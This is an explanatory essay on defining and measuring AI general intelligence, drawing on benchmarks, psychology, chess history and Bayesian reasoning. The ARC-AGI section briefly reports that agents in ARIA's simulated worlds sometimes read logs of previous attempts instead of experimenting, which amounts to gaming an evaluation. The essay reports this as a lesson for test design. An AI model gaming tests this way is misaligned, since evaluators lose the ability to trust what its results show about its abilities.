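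Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found something similar in real data from a test in which people and programs completed series of letters, such as a, d, g, j, which continues with m. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet were very capable but less general than most of the 48 people. They could solve some difficult series with this kind of pattern, but not simple series with other patterns. In another test, with 496 people and 23 mazes, there was almost no correlation between capability and generality. On a benchmark of simple learning tasks, however, machines were about as capable as people and more general.

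How general a system appears depends on how one measures difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs for identifying species of iris, a kind of decision tree was the most general under one measure of difficulty, and a different type of program was under another. The choice of measure matters even more when comparing people with AI, because tasks that are easy for one can be hard for the other. People find it easier to walk across a room than to multiply ten-digit numbers, but the multiplication is trivial for a computer. A model whose record looks very uneven on a human scale of difficulty might look more regular on a scale designed for machines.

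The metric also measures generality only within the chosen set of tasks. A program could be perfectly general at letter series and be unable to do anything else, so somebody still has to choose a broad set of tasks.

### Ten areas of human ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from psychology. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten areas drawn from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of research on which mental abilities tend to correlate. Each area is worth up to 10 points, and a system that scored all 100 would be an AGI.

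The tests are adapted from ones psychologists use on people, and many are simple. One question is whether it takes longer to make a sandwich than to bake bread. Other tests involve recalling a story, finding the rule behind a series of examples or keeping to a musical beat. Hendrycks and colleagues assessed two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
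| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The 57% score is for a model from 2025, not the best current AI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the original scores to describe a frontier model.

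GPT-5 does worst at storing long-term memories, where it scores zero. This inability to learn lastingly from experience also separates current language models from Pennachin and Goertzel's idea of an AGI. GPT-5's 10 for mathematics is just as important for judging discoveries, because the area covers arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus at the level of an educated adult. A model with 10 points can't gain any more by proving the Riemann hypothesis. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the score this way to measure breadth rather than the combined expertise of all humanity.

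The equal weights are easy to dispute. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that an AI with 90% for speed and nothing for storing memories would earn nine points from those two areas. He doubts that a system that can't retain anything new is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root instead would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it scored zero for memory. Neither 57 nor zero is obviously the right summary of the ten results, and the table is more informative than either.

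*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the psychological theory supplies a fixed set of abilities, but the researchers still have to choose how to adapt the tests, weight the areas and combine the scores. They also chose to leave out abilities such as touch and smell, some of which a household robot developer might want to include.

Human tests can also mislead because, as Legg and Hutter observed in 2007, they assume that the subject is not just a collection of separate programs for common test questions. This assumption is safe for a person but not for a computer. Hendrycks and colleagues try to reduce the risk by testing many specific abilities, so that a weakness doesn't go unnoticed when a system solves a task in a different way. They also describe types of task without fixing a set of questions, which makes it harder to train a model on the answers.

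### The no-free-lunch theorem

All four measures favour some tasks over others. Giving every possible problem the same weight might seem fairer, but it would make generality impossible.

Suppose a program has seen the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and must predict the next one. If every sequence is equally likely, the next digit is as likely to be 1 as 0, because for every sequence that continues the pattern there is another that doesn't. The past digits are therefore no evidence about the next one, and a program that always continues the pattern will be right half the time, as will one that always breaks it.

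The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, extends this kind of reasoning to methods for finding the best solution to a problem. Averaged over all possible problems, treated as equally likely, every method performs the same as random search, because its gains on some problems exactly balance its losses on others. A related result shows that, averaged over every rule that could have produced the data, no method of learning from examples predicts new cases better than any other.

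The theorem depends on the assumption that all problems are equally likely, which describes the world poorly. Most possible problems have no pattern, whereas the problems people care about have many regularities. Objects stay where they are, similar proteins tend to have similar shapes, and the same equation can describe falling apples and orbiting moons. The theorem is therefore consistent with one method beating another on every problem anyone is likely to meet.

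Legg and Hutter give a version of this answer to critics who thought the theorem made universal intelligence impossible. They point out that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they give simple environments more weight than complex ones. Chollet draws the more constructive lesson that a system has to make assumptions about its data to learn from it. People learn quickly because the assumptions they are born with suit the world they live in. A general AI would likewise need assumptions that suit a wide range of real problems, and it would do badly in worlds where those assumptions were false.

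### Are people general?

The theorem is also part of a dispute over whether even human intelligence is general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that it isn't. They say that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive what they are unable to do.

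Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best chess player in history. They point out that ordinary computers play far better than he does, and that such a program isn't very hard to write. Carlsen is therefore good at chess only by human standards. They add that many animals can do things that people can't do well, such as finding their way by echoes.

Goldfeder and colleagues also think that trying to build a general system is a mistake. A system with limited energy and computing power must divide them among all the tasks it learns, and learning one task can interfere with another. They cite AlphaFold as evidence that specialisation works, and conclude that people should use different AIs to predict protein structures and to fold laundry. Instead of AGI, they would aim for *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, an AI that can learn to outperform people at anything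 people do and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected to LeCun's position in December 2025, and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis argued that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would do well in every computable environment. Hassabis calls brains "extremely general", but he claims only that they are general in the sense of a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. He argues that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

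Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They doubt that the brain is equivalent to a Turing machine, but say it would make little difference if it were, because people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Being able to run any program is a weak kind of generality. A laptop with unlimited memory could run any program, but that wouldn't enable it to find the program that solves a new problem. Hassabis's argument depends on people being good at finding solutions, which the comparison with a Turing machine doesn't show.

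But the "minute fraction" argument has the same flaw as applying the no-free-lunch theorem to real life. It counts every possible problem equally, including those with no pattern to find. No system could do well on most of those, so they can't show that people are less general than something else. The chess example is about a real task, but it mostly shows that people play chess worse than computers, rather than how wide a range of things people can do. Carlsen learned chess with a brain that did not evolve for it, and he can also drive, cook and learn a language.

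Chollet's position lies between theirs. He compares the mind to the body, which evolved for life on the African savanna and can also swim across lakes and climb Mount Everest, but would die almost everywhere else in the universe. People's mental abilities likewise extend well beyond the tasks they evolved for, but not to every possible task. When people see a small number of points on a map, they are good at finding the shortest route that visits them all. They are worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. The two tasks look almost the same, but only finding short routes resembles something people needed to do in the past.

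Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring speed of adaptation, which they acknowledge is close to Chollet's proposal, but speed alone doesn't account for prior experience, an important part of his definition. A model that has seen thousands of similar tasks in training will pick up a new one quickly, and an observer could mistake its earlier practice for adaptability. The proposal also covers only useful tasks, and they leave the definition of usefulness to others. Their case for specialists is stronger for protein structures than for mathematics, where OpenAI's model settled the Erdős problem without special training in the subject. They also accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common.

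### General at which tasks?

If no system can be good at everything, perhaps it makes no sense to call a system general without naming the tasks. Majumdar (2026) develops this idea mathematically in *The Relativity of AGI*. In his framework, the claim that a system is an AGI is incomplete until one specifies a set of tasks, the probability of encountering each one, a way to score performance, and a limit on resources such as computing time. The system must then satisfy nine conditions, including breadth, the ability to learn within a task, and transfer, meaning that practice on some tasks improves its performance on others.

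Majumdar proves that the same system can be an AGI for one distribution of tasks and not for another. The proof uses a system that is good at one task and bad at another, with a passing score set between its scores on the two. The system passes if the distribution contains only the first task and fails if it contains only the second.

He also proves that a change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop meeting the breadth condition. Suppose the condition requires a system to succeed on 95% of the tasks it faces, and there is at least one task it can't do. If that task's share of the total rises by 6 percentage points, the system no longer meets the condition. Majumdar describes such changes as "arbitrarily small", but his proof requires the shift to be larger than the failure rate the definition allows, which is 5% in this example. A smaller shift is enough only if the system was already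 close to the limit. The theorem also doesn't show that such shifts are likely in practice.

In the example of Legg and Hutter's measure, which of the three agents wins depends on how weight is distributed across the environments. With the original weights, the specialist in the simplest environment wins with 0.5. With equal weights, the generalist wins with 0.4, and each specialist scores about 0.33. One can avoid choosing weights by judging each agent on its worst environment, where the generalist scores 0.4 and the specialists score zero. Majumdar rejects this option because adding one impossible task would reduce every system's score to zero.

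Majumdar's argument is convincing against anyone who calls a system general without saying at which tasks, but it doesn't make every comparison a matter of taste. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' areas and better in seven, so it would rank at least as high under any weighting. Claude and AlphaFold are harder to rank, because AlphaFold is better at predicting protein structures and Claude is better at almost everything else people do with computers. Claude is therefore more general unless one gives nearly all the weight to predicting protein structures.

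## What would show that a system's reasoning is general?

Claude can do far more kinds of tasks than AlphaFold, but that range alone doesn't show that its reasoning is general. A system might have learned each skill separately, as a traveller can memorise a phrasebook without learning any grammar. Most of the evidence researchers look for falls under six criteria.

| Criterion | A system would pass if | A system would fail if |
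|---|---|---|
| Breadth: success in domains it was not trained for | It had never seen a chess game but could play sensibly after reading the rules | It succeeded only in subjects that its training covered |
| Far transfer: practice on one task helps with a dissimilar one | Practice in geometry made it better at finding faults in engines | Practice in geometry improved only its geometry |
| Stability: rewording a problem doesn't change the result | It did equally well after someone changed the names and the order of the sentences | It gave the textbook answer to a famous riddle even after someone had altered a crucial detail |
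| Learning from few examples | It worked out an unfamiliar rule from three examples | It needed thousands of examples of the same rule |
| Chaining: combining known steps into longer sequences than any in its training | It practised multiplying five-digit numbers and could then multiply twenty-digit ones | Its accuracy collapsed just beyond the longest training example |
| Framing: setting up the problem itself | It looked at raw observations and decided what needed explaining and how to describe it | A person had to choose the goal and put the data into a suitable form |

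The breadth of a chatbot's reasoning is hard to check, because its training text covers almost every subject and nobody has read it all. A model that is good at both geometry and engines may have practised both. To test for far transfer, where practice in one subject improves performance in a very different one, researchers must compare the same system before and after practice.

Stability and chaining help to distinguish reasoning from recall. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) describes conflicting studies of whether language models can work out what people believe. OpenAI's GPT-4 did about as well as people on most standard tests, but other researchers found that models did much worse on questions reworded to be misleading. Even a system that shows both stability and chaining may be narrow. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers as reliably as short ones, up to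 the limit of its display, but can't do anything outside arithmetic.

People still do much of the framing in AI discovery, for example when they write AlphaEvolve's evaluators or decide what AlphaFold should predict.

### Do people meet the criteria?

Bakshi points out that people are the only example of general intelligence available for study. If people fail a criterion, it can't be a requirement for general intelligence, however desirable it might be in a machine.

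People do badly on far transfer. In 2016 the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of chess lessons in schools. Pupils who took the lessons scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than other pupils on tests of mathematics, reading and other mental abilities, enough to move an average pupil to about the 63rd percentile. But hardly any of the studies gave the comparison group a different new activity, so the gains may have come from novelty or the expectations of teachers and pupils.

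Sala and Gobet reviewed the evidence on chess, music and memory training in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017). In all three fields, the better-designed experiments tended to find smaller effects. Their analysis of working-memory training in children found a gain of 0.46 standard deviations on similar memory tasks and only 0.12 on dissimilar ones. Sala and Gobet think expertise depends largely on recognising patterns specific to a field. For example, a chess master has learned thousands of arrangements of pieces, but knowing them doesn't help with algebra.

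School may be an exception. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) estimated that an extra year of education raises intelligence test scores by one to five IQ points. School lasts much longer than a course of chess lessons and covers many subjects, so this is evidence that broad practice has broad benefits, but weaker evidence that excelling at one thing does.

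People are not very stable reasoners either. The best-known demonstration is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the task is to turn over only the cards needed to find out whether the rule is true. The right choice is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose E alone or E and 4, and about one in ten gets it right.

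Griggs and Cox (1982), in *The elusive thematic-materials effect in Wason's selection task*, gave students a version of the task about drinking. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards showed a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. About 73% correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, but no student solved the version with letters and numbers. Some psychologists object that the two versions may not be equivalent, because catching rule-breakers is a different task from finding out whether a rule is true. Even so, few people seem to apply the logic of "if" the same way to every subject.

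People do better on the other criteria. Most adults can learn a new card game from a short explanation and a practice round. With pencil and paper, they can multiply longer numbers than they did at school, though they make more mistakes as the numbers grow. They also frame problems all the time, for example when they notice that the house is cold and decide whether to check the boiler or the windows. They meet the breadth criterion only in a modest sense, since nobody can perform surgery without training, but they can learn a very wide range of things.

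People therefore don't meet strict standards of far transfer and stability. Far transfer would be strong evidence of general reasoning in an AI, but its absence would not show that the AI was narrow. Stability is still worth testing if the standard is people's error rate on the same questions rather than perfection. Developers may reasonably want a machine to be more reliable than a person, but that is a product requirement and has little to do with generality.

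### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles test breadth and learning from few examples. Each puzzle has a different rule, which the solver must infer from a few pairs of grids. In one puzzle from the first version, the first grid in each pair has green lines on a black background, and the second is the same except that some of the black squares have turned yellow. The solver has to notice that the yellow squares are exactly those completely enclosed by green, and then colour a new grid correctly. If a green line curls round without closing, the squares inside the curl stay black.

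There have been three versions, which a foundation called ARC Prize maintains:

- ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles like the one with green lines. Two people who tried the private test questions scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By 2025 the best AI systems scored around 90%.
- ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules that are more resistant to trying every possibility. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle.
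- ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning.

In the 2025 contest for ARC-AGI-2, 1,455 teams competed under tight limits on computing. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the best entry solved 24% of the private puzzles for $0.20 each. Those limits did not apply to commercial models, and in February 2026 Google announced that its Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%.

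A narrow system can get a high score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the contest entries as methods built for the competition. Such an entry may learn each new rule from a few examples and still be useless for anything except coloured grids. The same score is better evidence of general reasoning when it comes from a model that can also write letters and prove theorems, provided its developers didn't train it heavily on similar puzzles.

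ARC-AGI-3 also tests part of the framing criterion, because players have to work out the goal for themselves. The scoring compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number people need, so trying every button lowers the score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) called the games easy for people but still hard for AI. However, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system, Tycho, that scored 100% on the public demonstration games in July 2026, at a cost of $2,986. Tycho's language model plays each game within one long conversation. It can also have a program built to simulate the game's rules, try to prove the simulation wrong, and use it to plan moves.

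Tycho's score shows that a system built around a language model can discover unfamiliar rules by experiment. It is weaker evidence of breadth, because anyone can study the public games and adapt a system to them, which is why the official test uses hidden games. People also framed part of the problem by designing Tycho to build and test simulations, though they left it to discover each game's rules.

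Hiding the test is not always enough. ARIA, a British government research agency, put AI agents into simulated worlds and scored them on whether they could find the hidden rules (ARIA, 2026). In early runs, agents that could see old logs or shared folders sometimes tried to read previous attempts instead of experimenting. An evaluator who looked only at the final answers could have mistaken this for scientific reasoning.

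### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models answer easy questions reliably. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. A variant might rename the people in a question, reorder its clauses or change the layout of a picture. The correct answer can change, but the reasoning needed to find it stays the same.

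Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer correctly on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
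| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be consistent over 16 tries. Some of this drop occurs because a small chance of error on each try adds up. The exam is also harder for AI than its simple questions suggest, because it includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models got wrong.

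The pattern of errors is more informative than the totals. A model that lacked an ability, such as counting partly hidden objects, should tend to fail all four questions in a family. In most of the families where the 12 best models made any mistake, they missed only one question and got the other three right every time. Different models also tended to miss the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and rarely had trouble with the others. So the models usually had the relevant ability, but some detail of a particular question made them fail.

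Most of those details were visual. About 73% of the wrong answers came from perceptual errors, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped little with these. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. A person who reasons well but has poor eyesight would make similar mistakes, so these errors are weak evidence against general reasoning.

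About 8% of the wrong answers are stronger evidence against general reasoning. In these, the model either overlooked a changed detail and solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise. The stability criterion is meant to detect this failure, which was rare among the best models. People made a similar mistake when the researchers asked about an event that had never happened, and three out of four people named a real treaty.

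People got 90.8% of the original questions right without calculators or web searches. This figure is inflated because the researchers had already removed every question that fewer than three in four people solved. Before the removal, people had scored 80.3%. Each person also answered only the original question in a family, and only once, so nobody knows how often people would get 16 in a row. On the available evidence, the best models are at least as stable as people on easy written questions and less dependable at interpreting pictures.

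### Hassabis's 1911 test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed a much harder test. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he said a system that could do this would be an AGI.

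The test would be demanding because a derivation would need a long chain of mathematics and the model would have very little data to learn from. The main known discrepancy with Newton's theory was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit. Success would be weaker evidence of breadth, since the training text would be full of physics, and no evidence of stability or of whether practice in physics improves other skills. Yet Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which one brilliant result in physics wouldn't establish. Failure would show even less, because almost no physicist of the time could have passed.

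The test covers framing only if the instructions leave the framing to the model. If the researchers ask for a theory in which matter curves space, they have done the hardest part themselves. The cutoff date also affects how much framing is left to do. Einstein realised in 1907 that a falling person feels no gravity, and in 1911 he published an argument that gravity bends light. A model with a 1911 cutoff could have both in its training data, so it would start with some of Einstein's own framing.

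Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models can't do the framing. He distinguishes deduction, which draws conclusions from premises, and induction, which finds regularities in many examples, from *abduction*, which invents a hypothesis to explain what one has seen. He accepts that a modern language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions. But he thinks it could not come up with the assumptions, because there was too little data to find them by induction, and deduction could not prove them because they were premises. He proposes giving AI a model of the physical world in which to run thought experiments.

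Zahavy is right that deriving theorems and choosing premises are different abilities, but his claim that language models are structurally incapable of abduction goes beyond his evidence. Tycho has to propose rules that explain what just happened in a game, which is a small-scale form of abduction. Inventing a theory of gravity is far harder, but the difference may only be one of degree.

Several people have trained models on historical text alone. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained one only on text from before 1900, then gave it clues, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. But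 it mostly failed, producing plausible phrases in the style of old physics books. Hla also made a version with a later cutoff, *GPT-1905*, which has 3.29 billion parameters and learned from about 40 billion tokens (fragments of text).

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a larger model of 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. To test its breadth, they showed it a few programs in Python, a language from the 1990s that its training could not have covered, and asked it to write new ones. Even with 100 tries at each problem, it could write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. Its best-known success was real but very small. Given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

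Historical language models are too weak for us to learn much about current AI from their failures. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave several of them easy multiple-choice science questions. Their own model, with 7.24 billion parameters, got 43% right and talkie got 56%, while a modern model with 4 billion parameters got 77%. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that historical models were the best at judging which answers suited a period, but could not compete with commercial models at writing such answers.

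More text would help, but the supply is limited and much of it is badly scanned. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text. Unless models learn much more from each page, nobody will be able to give the test to a model as capable as today's best.

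Keeping out later knowledge is also difficult. Old books often have modern introductions or footnotes, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. An early version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the larger one contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps and editors' notes from their texts, but they acknowledge that some leaks are almost unavoidable.

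One way to check a model's training cutoff is to measure surprise, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the wording of an event's description. Surprise should rise for events after the cutoff, and Luo and colleagues found that it did. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, found a gradual rise that began before 1840. Other models of older text also showed a rise, including some whose training data didn't stop at 1840. A rise therefore can't rule out that a few later pages leaked into the training data, and a few pages from a later physics textbook would be enough to invalidate the 1911 test.

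## When is success in one domain evidence of general ability?

People often judge each other's general ability from one impressive success. An employer who learns that an applicant has won a mathematics prize will expect her to write a clear report as well, and will usually be right. Applied to AI, the same reasoning becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. People need general reasoning to do this task.
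2. The system did the task.
3. If people need general reasoning to do a task, machines need it too.
4. Therefore the system has general reasoning.

The computer scientist David Gelernter rejected an argument of almost the same form in *How Hard Is Chess*, published in Time magazine in May 1997, during Deep Blue's second match against Garry Kasparov. The argument was that Deep Blue must have been thinking, because no human can play chess without thinking or beat the world champion even once without considerable intelligence. But people also have to use their minds to do arithmetic, and they conclude from calculators that arithmetic doesn't require a mind, rather than that calculators have minds.

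Gelernter was asking whether Deep Blue had a mind, which is Searle's question, but his calculator example is just as good an objection to the argument about general reasoning. It doesn't challenge the first two premises, which concern people and a result, but it refutes the third, which is the only one that connects people with machines.

A machine can succeed in one domain without having general ability because, as Chollet argues, engineers can give it a skill that people have to learn. People also think slowly and can keep only a few things in mind at once, so they need judgement where a fast machine can try the possibilities.

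### Chess as a test case

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the creators of Logic Theorist, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A year later he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reports in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) that their own chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960.

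In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Ernest Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

Dreyfus was far more sceptical about AI, but he also expected a strong chess program to need something like human judgement. He compared people with MacHack, a 1960s program that once spent 15 minutes examining 26,000 possibilities for a single move. A person considers one or two hundred at most. Dreyfus argued that a good player first notices something promising, such as an undefended rook, and then works through the moves. In the early 1970s he wrote that MacHack seemed to have stopped improving, and that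 this was unsurprising given the limits of digital computers.

Deep Blue overcame the problem mainly by searching much faster. It generated possible moves, replies to them, replies to those replies and so on. It scored the resulting positions with a formula its engineers had tuned, and chose the move that led to the best position it could force. If each player has about 30 legal moves per turn, two moves by each side can lead to about 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 positions. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Deep Blue's speed at 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's at two. At those speeds, Deep Blue could examine all 810,000 in four thousandths of a second, while Kasparov would need nearly five days.

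Deep Blue's skill at chess was useless for anything else. Davis noted that it couldn't answer elementary questions about chess itself, such as whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. He was writing after the first match, in February 1996, which Kasparov won after losing the opening game. Davis thought Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to find the machine's weaknesses, an ability close to what Hofstadter had in mind. But an improved Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997 without acquiring that ability. Davis had allowed for this, and argued that a reasoner who could step back would still be far more adaptable than one who couldn't. That is plausible, but it means winning at chess is a poor test of the ability to step back.

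Hofstadter had already changed his mind after the opening game in 1996. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he said, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He added that a machine can play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings, but he still thought that music and literature required a soul.

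The evidence justified Hofstadter in changing his mind, although his reversal could look like an example of the AI effect. Deep Blue's speed explained how it could win without human judgement, and because it could do nothing else, its success showed that winning didn't require general ability.

Simon knew the same facts but said that Deep Blue was thinking. He admitted he had not foreseen how much brute force would contribute, but pointed out that the program also recognised and discarded useless lines of play, as people do. He and Hofstadter disagreed about what to call thinking, and Simon's broader use of the word did not imply that Deep Blue could do anything besides play chess.

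### Comparing likelihoods

Deep Blue refutes the claim that machines need general reasoning for every task that requires it in people. Some tasks might still be very hard for a machine without it, so success can be evidence of general ability without being proof. How strong the evidence is depends on how much more likely a general system would be to succeed than a narrow one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, expresses this as:

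odds after the success = odds before × (general system's chance of success ÷ narrow system's chance of success)

Suppose the odds that a system is general are 1 to 9 before anyone sees it try the task. All numbers here are illustrative. Among 1,000 such systems, 100 would be general and 900 narrow. If a general system succeeds with probability 0.6, about 60 of the 100 would succeed.

If engineers built the narrow systems specifically for this task, those systems might succeed with probability 0.5. Then 450 of them succeed, and 60 of the 510 successful systems are general. Success therefore raises the probability that a system is general only from 10% to about 12%.

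If none of the narrow systems was built for the task, each might have a 0.02 chance of success. Then 18 of the 900 narrow systems would succeed, and 60 of the 78 successful systems, or about 77%, would be general. The same success is therefore strong evidence of general ability only when a narrow system would have been unlikely to achieve it.

Deep Blue is an even more extreme case than the first example. Nearly everyone would lose to Kasparov, so a machine with the general ability of an ordinary person would probably lose too. If its chance of winning were 0.01, and that of a machine built to play chess were 0.5, a win would reduce the probability of general ability from 10% to about 0.2%. In 1997, a machine that played better chess than any human was more likely to be a specialist than a generalist.

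The calculation is useful only while there is real doubt about the system. AlphaFold can only take questions about molecules, so better protein predictions could not make it a plausible general reasoner. People already know that Claude can do many kinds of task, so the calculation is more useful for judging whether it solved a problem by general reasoning or by some narrower means, such as recalling a similar solution.

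### What an observer needs to know

An observer needs to know what a system's builders designed it to do. In the early 1960s Simon described a program that found chess combinations "as difficult as any that have been recorded in chess history". According to Dreyfus, the article mentioned without emphasis that the program handled only endings in which it could keep giving check. Check leaves the opponent few legal replies, so the program had much less to search than it would in an ordinary game. An observer who missed this restriction could easily have mistaken the result for a large advance in chess as a whole.

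The system's training data also matters. If a narrow system had been trained on problems very similar to the one it solved, its chance of success might be 0.3 instead of 0.02. Success would then raise the probability of general ability only to about 18%.

Even experts can mistake an old result for a new one. The cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby praised an early geometry program for discovering a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The proof was of an elementary theorem, that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and Dreyfus found that it went back to Pappus, in about AD 300. The program had no access to Pappus's work, so it may still have found the proof independently. A language model might have been trained on the proof, in which case mistaking it for a new one would matter much more.

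A system can also do well on a test by learning a shortcut instead of the ability the test is supposed to measure, and the test's name can then make a narrow success look general. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) gives the example of language benchmarks with names such as "General Language Understanding Evaluation". Many of them contained statistical patterns that let a machine choose the right answer without the skill being tested. When machines outscored people on these benchmarks, headlines announced that computers were better at reading.

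Third, we need to know how many attempts went unreported. Dreyfus complains that Newell, Shaw and Simon said nothing while their chess program lost its five or six recorded games and other scholars praised machine chess. Dreyfus was openly hostile to their claims, but selective reporting is a serious problem even when everyone is honest.

Suppose engineers try a narrow system on 50 problems, and it has an independent 2% chance of solving each one. The chance that it solves at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A general system with a 60% chance on each problem is almost certain to solve at least one. If the engineers announce a solved problem and don't mention the failures, the announcement raises the probability that the system has general ability only from 10% to about 15%.

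| What happened (illustrative numbers) | Chance for a general system | Chance for a narrow system | Probability that the system is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers built the narrow system for the task | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12% |
| The narrow system had seen similar problems in training | 0.6 | 0.3 | 18% |
| Nobody had prepared the narrow system for the task | 0.6 | 0.02 | 77% |
| As in the row above, but engineers tried 50 problems and announced only a success | Nearly 1 | 0.64 | 15% |

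The remedy in the last case is to publish the number of attempts. The general system should solve about 30 of the 50 problems and the narrow system about one, so the full record would leave little doubt about which is which. Likewise, an AI proof of a famous theorem is easier to interpret when the developer also lists the problems the model failed to solve.

### Is a narrow success a first step?

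Deep Blue wasn't generally intelligent, but it could still have been a step towards a machine that was. Kurzweil's prediction that narrow AI would gradually broaden encourages this view. Dreyfus had objected to such reasoning decades earlier, when two AI researchers defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. He replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

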